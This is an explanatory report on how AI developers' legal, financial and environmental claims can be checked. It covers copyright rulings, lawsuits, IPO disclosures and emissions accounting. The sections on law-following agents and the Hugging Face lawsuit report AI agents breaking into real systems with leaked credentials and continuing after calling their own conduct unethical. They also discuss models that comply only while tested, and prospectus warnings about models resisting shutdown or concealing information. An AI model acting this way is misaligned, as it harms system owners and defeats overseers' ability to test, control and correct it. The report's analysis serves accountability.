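Developers train frontier models on enormous collections of text, much of it under copyright, and they copied a great deal of it without asking. OpenAI defended this in a January 2024 blog post: "Training is fair use, but we provide an opt-out". OpenAI is claiming that the law permits the copying, while offering publishers an opt-out that, in its view, US law does not require.

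Fair use is a defence in US law that allows some copying without permission. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, including whether it turns the original into something new; the nature of the original work; how much the defendant copied; and the effect on the market for the original. No formula exists for combining them, so it is hard for a developer to be sure in advance that its training is lawful.

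Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books Anthropic used to train Claude. Judge William Alsup found that training on the books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued it had brought too little evidence that its training harmed the market for their books. He warned that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

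EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* reports that each judge ruled only on the facts before him. Meta can truthfully say it won, but it cannot cite the ruling as proof that its training was lawful in general. Other authors with better evidence could sue over similar conduct and win.

The Bartz case also revealed facts that Anthropic had not volunteered. Courts can make a company hand over internal records, and the writers who sued used such records to show that Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate sites. The Stanford transparency researchers found that developers disclose little about their training data, so a lawsuit is one of the few ways an outsider can check a claim about where the data came from.

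### The Bartz settlement

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. The settlement covers about 500,000 books, at roughly $3,000 per book.

Anthropic could have lost far more in court than it paid to settle. Under US law, a court can award between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work, though the top figure applies only to wilful infringement. For 500,000 books, the range is $375 million to $75 billion. Anthropic paid four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. A company facing that range might well settle even if it thought it would probably win on appeal.

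The settlement is stronger evidence than most settlements, because Alsup had already ruled against Anthropic on the pirated library. But Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing, and the case ended before an appeals court could review his ruling. Alsup had found the training itself lawful, and the settlement resolved claims about how Anthropic got the books, so Mills misreads the case in describing the $1.5 billion as a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material. A developer that bought and scanned every book would have faced little legal risk under the ruling.

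### The first ruling on appeal

On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use (reported in Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). ROSS, a start-up, built a search engine to answer legal questions with passages from court opinions. Anyone may copy the opinions, but the system had to learn which passages answered which questions, so a contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos. The contractor took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw database. The trial judge compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of the headnotes.

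The appeals court upheld the ruling against ROSS. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's, wanted to compete with Westlaw directly, and ran advertisements comparing the two products.

Frontier developers can argue that their position differs because ROSS's system wrote nothing new and most authors do not compete with a chatbot company. Yet ROSS lost even though its product returned only passages from public court opinions, and a chatbot that can write a substitute for the text it learned from may be harder to defend. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, reads the ruling as a bad sign for generative AI companies. Mills goes further and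 reads it as ruling out fair use wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging. The court's own summary of its holding is narrower and rests on similar purpose and direct competition. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that nobody can own wording that is almost the only way to express an idea.

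The next important ruling may come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing a group of copyright cases against OpenAI. The defendants have asked him to rule in their favour without a trial. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, opposes them in a brief, arguing that training is not transformative, that a market for training licences already exists, and that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against fair use. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by the technology industry's trade association, CCIA, takes the opposite view and calls these cases the most important opportunity yet to settle the question.

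In 2025 both California judges rejected the argument about licences as circular, because authors lose licence fees only if the law entitles them to charge for training. If Stein accepts it, though, every deal OpenAI has signed with a publisher becomes evidence that a market exists, so a company that voluntarily paid for some of its data would have weakened its defence for the rest.

### The copyright chapter of the EU Code

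European law starts from a different rule. A company may copy works for text and data mining if it has lawful access to them, unless the rightsholder has reserved the right. An opt-out that OpenAI offers as a courtesy in the United States can therefore be binding in the EU. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to:

- adopt a copyright policy, keep it up to date and put someone in charge of it;
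- copy only lawfully accessible material when they crawl the web, without getting around paywalls or similar barriers, and leave out sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers;
- obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what automated programs should not visit, and other common machine-readable signals;
- reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works in their answers;
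- name a contact for rightsholders and accept complaints from them.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

The promise about robots.txt is the easiest for an outsider to check. A publisher can check its server logs to see whether a company's crawler fetched pages that the file disallows, provided the crawler is identified accurately. The promise about answers is much looser, because it requires safeguards that are "appropriate and proportionate". The Code also encourages but does not require companies to publish a summary of their copyright policy, so outsiders may never see the full document.

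Signing does not settle whether a company has complied with copyright law, and the promises do little for authors whose work has already been used to train a model. The promises do overlap with current disputes elsewhere. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026 under US law, alleging among other things that it circumvented technical protections on their content. If a court upheld that allegation, the next question would be whether Anthropic did the same in Europe after it signed.

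### Italy's case against OpenAI

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, investigated whether OpenAI had one. In March 2023, days after a fault had shown some ChatGPT users other people's chat titles and payment details, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and brought it back about four weeks later with fuller privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

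In December 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal ground, told people too little about this, failed to report the March 2023 breach to the regulator, and lacked proper age checks. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate and saying it was nearly twenty times the company's Italian revenue for the period. In March 2026 a court in Rome reportedly annulled the decision.

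The annulment vindicates OpenAI's claim to have acted lawfully if the judges accepted that it had a valid legal ground for training. If they found only that the Garante lacked jurisdiction or acted too late, they left open whether the training was lawful. The order of March 2023 achieved more in practice than the fine, because it led OpenAI to change its product within a month.

### Designing agents to refuse unlawful acts

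A company's staff handle training data and user records, but an AI agent can itself do things that would be illegal for a person, such as breaking into a server. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that agents, especially in high-stakes settings such as government, should be "law-following". Such an agent serves its user but refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out legal ones. Suppose a company asks an agent to find out what a rival charges, and the agent comes across a leaked password to the rival's files. A law-following agent would leave the password alone and look for published prices. O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent that would use the password an "AI henchman".

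Under the law-following AI proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. An agent would be a "legal actor", whose conduct a court could judge lawful or unlawful without it being a legal person. In a critique titled *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) thinks this is the most feasible part of the plan. Spanish law already lets claimants sue some investment funds that have no legal personality, and fines could similarly come out of money set aside for the agent.

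The case for building AI agents to obey the law, instead of suing afterwards, is that lawsuits often come too late or cannot succeed. Governments and their officials are immune from many claims, and an AI agent does not fear prison. At an August 2025 workshop on the idea, some participants thought ordinary liability would restrain private companies well enough, according to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Others doubted it, because companies insure themselves against claims and insurance seems to have done little to improve cybersecurity.

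An agent must know the law to follow it. In tests that O'Keefe and colleagues cite, GPT-4 applied legal rules correctly to given facts 82.2% of the time, while models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. Newer models are much better. By spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 was earning A+ grades on some law school exams, so knowing the law is now probably a smaller obstacle than getting agents to follow it.

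Harder choices remain over which laws an agent should follow and how strictly. People tolerate many laws partly because nobody enforces them every time. Workshop participants gave the example of European privacy law, where automatic enforcement could give rarely used rules effects that legislators never intended. Where the law is unclear, an agent could try to predict how a court would rule. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the agent would have to exclude some ways of winning from its prediction, since an agent that planned to bribe the judge or hide the evidence might correctly predict that it would win.

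Many offences also depend on intent or knowledge, which are hard to establish in a machine. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that courts could look for a functional equivalent of a mental state. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also raises the problem that some acts are harmless when a person does them but damaging when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. An agent could therefore cause such harm while obeying every existing law.

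Hernandez Delgado's two main objections are technical. The first is that an agent trained on the letter of the law may find a loophole, while one that follows its spirit needs moral judgment, which the proposal was meant to avoid. This seems partly right, but the law still gives developers a more definite standard, because courts can settle what a statute means and no equivalent authority exists for moral disputes. The second is "performative compliance", in which a model obeys during testing and stops when oversight weakens. This is harder to answer, because a developer would certify its agents on the basis of tests.

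The break-ins of 2026 show two ways such an agent could fail. Anthropic's models wrongly concluded that real systems were part of a fictional exercise. Even perfect knowledge of computer-crime law would not have stopped them, because breaking into a fictional system is legal. Some of OpenAI's agents seem to have recognised the problem. According to the lawsuit described below, METR found reasoning in which agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", yet they carried on. It is doubtful that this conduct broke the rule against illegal activity in OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI wrote the Model Spec for the models that power its products, and it could argue that experimental models in an internal test were not products.

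### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in

On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its models' intrusion into Hugging Face. Duball calls the case a class action, a suit on behalf of a group of people with the same claim, but Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST is representing itself. LASST bases its right to sue on its own injury, saying its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident.

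LASST alleges that OpenAI violated section 502 of California's Penal Code, which makes it illegal to access a computer system, or cause someone to access it, knowingly and without permission. It is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties challenge unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes how LASST tries to block the most obvious defense, that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. LASST relies on section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2026, which bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

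This rule removes one defence, but LASST still has to prove the rest of its case. The hardest part will probably be proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly". LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", where willful blindness means deliberately avoiding learning what was going on. Its best evidence may be the timing. According to the complaint, on 5 July OpenAI took offline a tool that its agents had seized, and on 7 July it resumed the tests, three days before the agents began using leaked Hugging Face credentials. If a court believes OpenAI's account that its leaders misunderstood the earlier warnings, it may conclude that the company was careless but did not know that its models would enter anyone else's systems.

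OpenAI could also dispute LASST's right to sue. The rule on autonomy applies to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents entered the systems of Hugging Face, which has not sued. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can sue under the Unfair Competition Law if it diverted staff time to counter an unlawful practice, as long as the work was not preparation for the lawsuit. LASST's briefings might qualify.

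An OpenAI spokesperson called the break-in "a serious incident" but the lawsuit "completely without merit". *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the company rejects the claims. California has filed a separate suit over the break-in.

LASST is asking for a court order rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, whether through its staff or its agents. The law already forbids this, so the order would largely repeat it, as a company's promise to obey the law does. But a company that breaks a court order can be held in contempt, so the judge could punish OpenAI for the next break-in without a new lawsuit.

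## How can a claim to be economically viable be tested?

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors, equal to about a third of its revenue for that year. It could afford this because it had just raised $13 billion from investors. A company in that position stays in business only while investors keep funding it. In its stronger form, a claim to be economically viable means that revenue will eventually cover the cost of training the models, running them for customers and financing both.

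A developer has to pay for its safeguards, and for pledges such as covering its data centres' electricity costs. Safeguards can also reduce revenue. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. That revenue, $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, exceeded the company's operating loss of $1.26 billion for the period. Cutting off all these customers would probably have deepened the loss, even after some savings on computing. Competition has already led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause, and a company short of cash would be under more pressure to abandon its commitments.

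### How a growing company can run out of money

Developers often quote a revenue run rate, also called annualised revenue, which scales up revenue from a short recent period to a full year. A company that took in $2 million in December has a run rate of $24 million, whatever it earned in the other eleven months. Companies calculate it in different ways. Augment Pulse, a newsletter whose publisher holds a stake in Anthropic, warns investors not to treat it as an audited result.

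An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue, before interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. A purchase commitment is a contract to pay for something later. AI developers sign such contracts for computing capacity years ahead, and must make most of the payments even if customers don't appear.

Suppose Northmere AI, the invented company from the water example, starts with $20 million in cash. It expects its revenue to triple every year and signs computing contracts to match, but its revenue only doubles.

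| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, planned | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| Revenue, actual | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Computing commitments | 10 | 25 | 70 |
| All other costs, including security | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| Cash at year end, planned | 15 | 12 | 20 |
| Cash at year end, actual | 15 | 2 | −40 |

Northmere's revenue doubles every year, but it cannot pay its bills in the third year. It is $40 million short, and dismissing its whole staff, including the security team, would save at most $12 million. To test a developer's claim to be economically viable, an outsider therefore needs to know the size and due dates of its financial commitments and how much cash it holds, as well as its growth rate.

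### What the law requires of a prospectus

A private company in the United States can mostly keep these figures to itself. Fraud law covers what it tells its investors, but an investor who sues under the main federal rule has to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus, describes the main risks and contains annual accounts audited by an independent accounting firm. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the statement contained a material falsehood or a misleading omission. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake, and a wilful falsehood is a crime. The directors, the banks that sold the shares and, for the accounts it certified, the auditor are also liable unless they can show that they investigated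 with reasonable care.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does not vouch for the figures in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement of 26 October. The cover carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

Forecasts are harder to sue over than statements of fact. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects many forward-looking statements by listed companies if they come with meaningful warnings. This protection excludes initial public offerings, so it does not cover the forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus. Even so, a missed forecast isn't enough to win a case. Courts have long held that specific warnings can stop a forecast from being misleading, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. Now that Anthropic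 is listed, its new forecasts can qualify for the Act's protection, which makes them weaker evidence than the same words in the prospectus would have been.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) added third-quarter results to the company's registration statement on 2 November. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, above its proposed range of $70 to $78, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. The offering raised $81.3 billion, beating the record of $75 billion that SpaceX set in June (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

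The table combines Sacra's figures with the second-quarter profit reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The first-quarter loss is the nine-month total minus the second- and third-quarter results.

| 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Growth on previous quarter | Not shown | 144% | 47% |
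| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic blames the return to a loss mainly on $5 billion of short-term computing capacity, which costs more than capacity booked far ahead. It can avoid that premium by signing longer contracts, but then it has to pay even if demand falls.

Anthropic's third-quarter results differ widely by measure. Its adjusted operating margin was 15%, but this excludes the shares it gives to staff and about $2 billion for matching donations. Including those costs, the margin was −3%, an operating loss. The net loss was $23.3 billion, well above the quarter's revenue. Of that, $21.9 billion reflects changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it owed the holders of these notes, and it recorded the increase as a loss although no cash left the company. The operating loss is the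 most useful of the three measures for judging the business because it includes the full cost of staff and excludes changes in the value of the notes.

Anthropic's commitments are much larger than any of these figures. It has signed purchase contracts and leases worth about $895.4 billion, some running to 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

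Anthropic looks able to make the $69.8 billion of payments due in the twelve months after 30 September, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit before the share sale. Its ability to pay in later years depends on growth. It expects to spend about $447.5 billion of the total before 2031, which leaves about $378 billion for the three and a quarter years after the first. That is about $116 billion a year, compared with an annual rate of about $39 billion for computing and infrastructure in the third quarter.

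Anthropic's revenue would pass $116 billion a year within two quarters if it kept growing at 47% a quarter, but growth has already slowed sharply, and revenue also has to cover other costs. Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, about 1.5% of what it has committed to spend. Customers who pay for what they use provided 79% of its revenue so far this year, and these customers could leave much faster than Anthropic could end its leases.

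An auditor has probably not examined most of Anthropic's reported revenue. The third-quarter results are unaudited, and audits normally cover full years. Anthropic brought in $4.6 billion in 2025, its last full year, and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The company and its banks are still liable for errors in the unaudited figures, because Section 11 covers those too.

The risk factors in the prospectus are more candid than most of what developers say in public about their finances and products. Anthropic warns that its models may resist shutdown or conceal information, that liability for a catastrophe could exceed its insurance, and that stronger safeguards can delay releases. Such warnings help protect a company from lawsuits, so including them doesn't mean the company expects these things to happen. Mowshowitz (2026), who read the filing closely for *Anthropic Files Its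 S-1*, still thinks it plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Shareholders therefore can't simply insist that profit comes first. But the law does not set how much weight each of these gets, so this duty alone does not guarantee that Anthropic will keep paying for any particular safeguard when money is short.

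### What is known about OpenAI

OpenAI is still private, though it is preparing to sell shares in 2027. Its most reliable figures are for 2025, because the writer Ed Zitron published details of its audited accounts and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts that year's revenue at $13.07 billion, costs at $34 billion and operating loss at $20.92 billion. Nearly half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

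These accounts show how far a run rate can exceed a growing company's revenue for the year. In November 2025 Sam Altman posted on X that OpenAI expected to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion and had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. His forecast is compatible with the accounts, since revenue rose during the year, but anyone who took $20 billion as the year's revenue would have overestimated it by half. The commitments averaged $175 billion a year, more than thirteen times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Outsiders cannot tell from the $1.4 trillion total how much is firm and how much OpenAI could renegotiate.

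In November 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that annualised revenue had been close to $50 billion at the end of the third quarter. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal said it was still $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% less than the company had hoped. They mainly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's new model, GPT-6.2. The claim that growth stopped therefore rests on an official figure for September and an anonymous one for November.

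OpenAI did not offer a competing figure in its reply. A spokesman said the industry was "still in the very early stages" of realising the technology's economic potential, and pointed to advertising and cybersecurity. Annualised advertising revenue has risen from $2 billion to $3 billion, still only about 6% of the total, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 that draws on foreign press reports. Earlier in the year, after other reports of missed targets, Friar told Bloomberg that OpenAI faced a "vertical wall of demand" (The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*).

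Two flat months don't prove that OpenAI has stopped growing. Its revenue rose by about 50% in the third quarter, after it released a better-received model, and another good release could have the same effect. OpenAI also calculates its run rate by projecting a year of usage from recent data, so the figure can change quickly. A short pause matters more if a company has already planned its spending around growth, as Northmere did. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, 80% more than it forecast in January, and another $40 billion in 2027. It has cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $11 billion by 6 November.

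At next year's rate, $20 billion would last OpenAI six months. How worrying that is depends on how much cash the company already holds and when its contract payments fall due. It will have to disclose both if it files a prospectus.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion; filed | $13.1 billion; leaked audited accounts |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion; filed, unaudited | $13.5 billion; press reports |
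| Latest annualised revenue | $80 billion in October; Sacra's estimate | $50 billion in November; unnamed sources |
| Spending commitments | $895.4 billion; filed | About $1.4 trillion; Altman's post of November 2025 |

One company's losses are more than twenty times the other's, a gap that accounting choices can't easily explain. Comparing the run rates is less reliable, because neither comes from a filing and they may have been calculated differently.

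### Will the customers stay?

Optimists and sceptics mostly agree on Anthropic's reported figures but disagree about how long the revenue will last. Mowshowitz calls the company profitable, noting that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026 and still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. "Profitable" is generous, since Anthropic had an operating loss of about $0.7 billion in the same half-year. A company can lose money and gain cash if some of its costs, such as shares for staff, aren't paid in cash. But a company that gains cash isn't close to failing, and Mowshowitz is right that the huge net losses are a poor guide to the business.

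In June, the financial data company PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic 9.2 out of 10 for the quality of its revenue. Most of that revenue comes from businesses, and PitchBook expected existing business customers to spend at least 40% more each year. The later filing showed that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. But this growth happened during a boom, so it doesn't show how the same customers would spend in a downturn.

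The investor Steve Eisman argues that language models have no lasting competitive advantage, because customers can easily switch between them and cheap alternatives keep prices down, according to *钱”途未卜*, an article for China's Global Times (卓 and 陈, 2026). He sees the greatest danger in the infrastructure commitments of OpenAI and Anthropic, since a default by either could spread to its suppliers. Hebe Chen, an analyst at the broker Vantage, said OpenAI's results gave investors another tangible reason to question whether the AI boom can last.

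Some evidence supports Eisman's view. Sacra reports that many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models appear. The contract-review company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product. Price cuts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, though that is less than 4% of third-quarter revenue and demand more than made up for it.

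Easy switching threatens each developer but not necessarily the industry. If customers leave OpenAI for Anthropic, Anthropic can still pay its suppliers. Eisman's wider warning would come true only if prices fell faster than use grew, or if two companies had built capacity for the same customers. The second seems quite possible, because each has signed contracts that make sense only if it wins a very large share of the market.

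Investors have so far favoured the optimists' view of Anthropic. Its shares stood about 45% above the offer price on 4 December, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). But they had fallen below the offer price within a week of the offering, so the share price is not a steady guide.

Anthropic's route to viability may also conflict with its safety commitments. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic warns that it will lose to rivals without it. Anthropic's safety framework lists automated AI research as one of its severe risks. If Mowshowitz is right, being cautious about that risk would require the company to slow the work its revenue depends on.

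### What happened to Character.AI's promises

Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets to pay creditors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that on 14 October a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues".

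The company planned to auction its platform and its users' data on 1 December. On 24 November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the plan. By their account, which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises, the sale included chat histories from more than 21 million US accounts, each linked to a user's profile, and risk scores that the company had given to users it flagged. Over 2.1 million of the accounts were registered to minors. Some users had confided in characters that posed as therapists or doctors.

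The attorneys general quoted the line "we do not sell personal information" from the company's privacy policy and objected that users could not know who would get their chats. Only one bidder was disclosed before the auction, and it had been created one day before the company chose it (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, said the company was offering children's "innermost thoughts and deepest fears" for sale without meaningful safeguards (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*).

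A company's privacy promises keep some legal force in bankruptcy. If its policy forbids passing personal data to outsiders, US law allows a sale that breaks the policy only after the court has appointed a privacy ombudsman, held a hearing and considered the facts. But many privacy policies reserve the right to transfer data if the business changes ownership, so a promise not to "sell" data can be much narrower than users suppose. The people running a bankrupt company also have a duty to get a good price for its creditors, which gives them a reason to include users' chat histories in the sale, since a chat service is worth less without them.

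If a court allows such a sale, the chats pass to a new owner whom the users did not choose. The chats' protection then depends on what the sale contract and privacy law require of the buyer.

A frontier developer in the same position would also have model weights to sell, probably its most valuable asset, and its creditors would want the highest bid. A buyer large enough to fall under SB 53 would have to publish and follow a framework, but could write its own. The promises in the original developer's voluntary framework would bind the buyer only if the sale contract or the court required it.

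## How are claims about energy, emissions and water measured?

Developers' computing contracts pay for machines that need electricity and cooling water. The third Dumfries principle, that AI must "serve" the environment, includes no way to measure the use of either. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have set more precise targets, most with dates, and publish yearly figures that outsiders can compare with those targets. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publish no such company-wide figures for electricity, emissions or water.

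### Targets and latest results

*Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026) sets out Google's targets, and *Responsibly building the AI future* (Microsoft, 2026) sets out Microsoft's. Meta lists its goals on its sustainability page, and Amazon lists its own in its sustainability report for 2025. A net-zero company cuts its emissions and removes as much from the air as it still emits, while a carbon-negative company removes more than it emits. A water-positive company returns more water than it uses.

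| Company | Main targets | Latest reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Net zero and carbon-free electricity at every hour by 2030; replenish 120% of freshwater consumed by 2030 | 2025: emissions up 18%; replenished 78% |
| Microsoft | Carbon negative, water positive and zero waste by 2030 | Year to June 2025: 21.1 million tonnes, up 27% |
| Meta | Net zero and water positive in 2030 | 2025: 11.9 million tonnes, up 45% |
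| Amazon | Net zero by 2040; water-positive data centres by 2030 | 2025: 80.9 million tonnes, up 16%, including its shops and deliveries; 75% of the way to the water goal |
| OpenAI | Pay for its data centres' power and grid connections | No company-wide figures |
| Anthropic | Cover electricity price rises its data centres cause; buy carbon removal with other companies | No company-wide figures |
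| xAI | Pay for its data centres' power and grid connections | No company-wide figures |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the companies at the top of the table. Those companies' totals therefore include part of OpenAI's and Anthropic's footprints, but readers cannot tell how much.

All four companies that publish figures are moving away from their climate targets. ESG Dive reports that Google's emissions are 81% above their 2019 level. Brandt calls Google's net-zero and carbon-free energy targets "moonshots" that were "intentionally aspirational", which makes it hard to accuse Google of breaking them. Microsoft's sustainability chief, Melanie Nakagawa, declined to say directly that the company was on track for its 2030 targets, according to Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026).

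*Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) reports that Meta is the first of the four companies to say publicly that it is reconsidering its target dates, including 2030 for net zero. Meta blames AI growth beyond its expectations, slow connections of clean power to the grid, and a shortage of low-carbon building materials. It had promised to bring its supply-chain emissions back to their 2021 level, but they have more than doubled since that year.

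Amazon has kept its target date and added a new measure. *Amazon sets goal to cut electricity carbon intensity 65% by 2030* (Hurst, 2026) reports the company's promise to emit 65% less carbon per unit of electricity than in 2019. *Behind Amazon's new carbon-intensity pledge* (Clancy, 2026) links the goal to rising demand from data centres, though the goal covers all of Amazon's operations. Like the invented water promise by Northmere AI, the goal limits a ratio. Google used about 3.5 times as much electricity in 2025 as in 2019, and a company whose use grew that fast could meet Amazon's goal while emitting about 22% more from electricity. *Amazon's standard-bearer act on climate is wearing thin* (Newsday, 2026), a critical opinion column, focuses on Amazon's total emissions, which rose by more than 11 million tonnes in 2025.

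### Two emissions figures for the same electricity

Companies sort their emissions into three groups under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the usual accounting standard. Scope 1 covers emissions from what the company burns or leaks itself, such as diesel in a backup generator. Scope 2 covers emissions from the power stations that make the electricity it buys. Scope 3 covers most of the rest, including emissions from the factories that make its chips.

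Under the standard, a company should report two figures for its scope 2 emissions. The location-based figure multiplies the company's electricity use by the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based figure reflects the company's contracts. A wind or solar farm can sell a certificate for each megawatt-hour it generates, and a company that holds the certificate may count a megawatt-hour of its own use as clean.

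Suppose Northmere uses 2 million megawatt-hours in a year, on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. It buys certificates for all but 10,000 megawatt-hours.

| | Location-based | Market-based |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 2,000,000 MWh | 2,000,000 MWh |
| Covered by certificates | Ignored | 1,990,000 MWh |
| Electricity that counts | 2,000,000 MWh | 10,000 MWh |
| Emissions per MWh | 0.4 tonnes | 0.4 tonnes |
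| Reported emissions | 800,000 tonnes | 4,000 tonnes |

Real gaps can be wider. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) lists emissions from the company's electricity use in North America as 6,273,714 tonnes by the location-based method and 1,232 tonnes by the market-based method, a ratio of about 5,000 to one.

The climate benefit of the certificates depends on what would have happened without them. A bank may agree to finance a new solar farm because a company has signed a fifteen-year contract before it is built. If the company instead buys leftover certificates from an old wind farm, the farm would probably have generated the electricity anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft struggles to fulfill its 2030 sustainability promise amid carbon-heavy AI expansions* makes this point about the short-term certificates that Microsoft stopped using in February 2025.

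Microsoft's market-based electricity emissions rose by 945% in a year, from 0.26 million to 2.7 million tonnes. Its electricity use rose by only 24% and its location-based emissions by 21%, so most of the jump came from its decision to stop counting those certificates. The 945% figure alone could mislead readers into thinking that Microsoft had become far more careless, when it had arguably adopted a more honest method.

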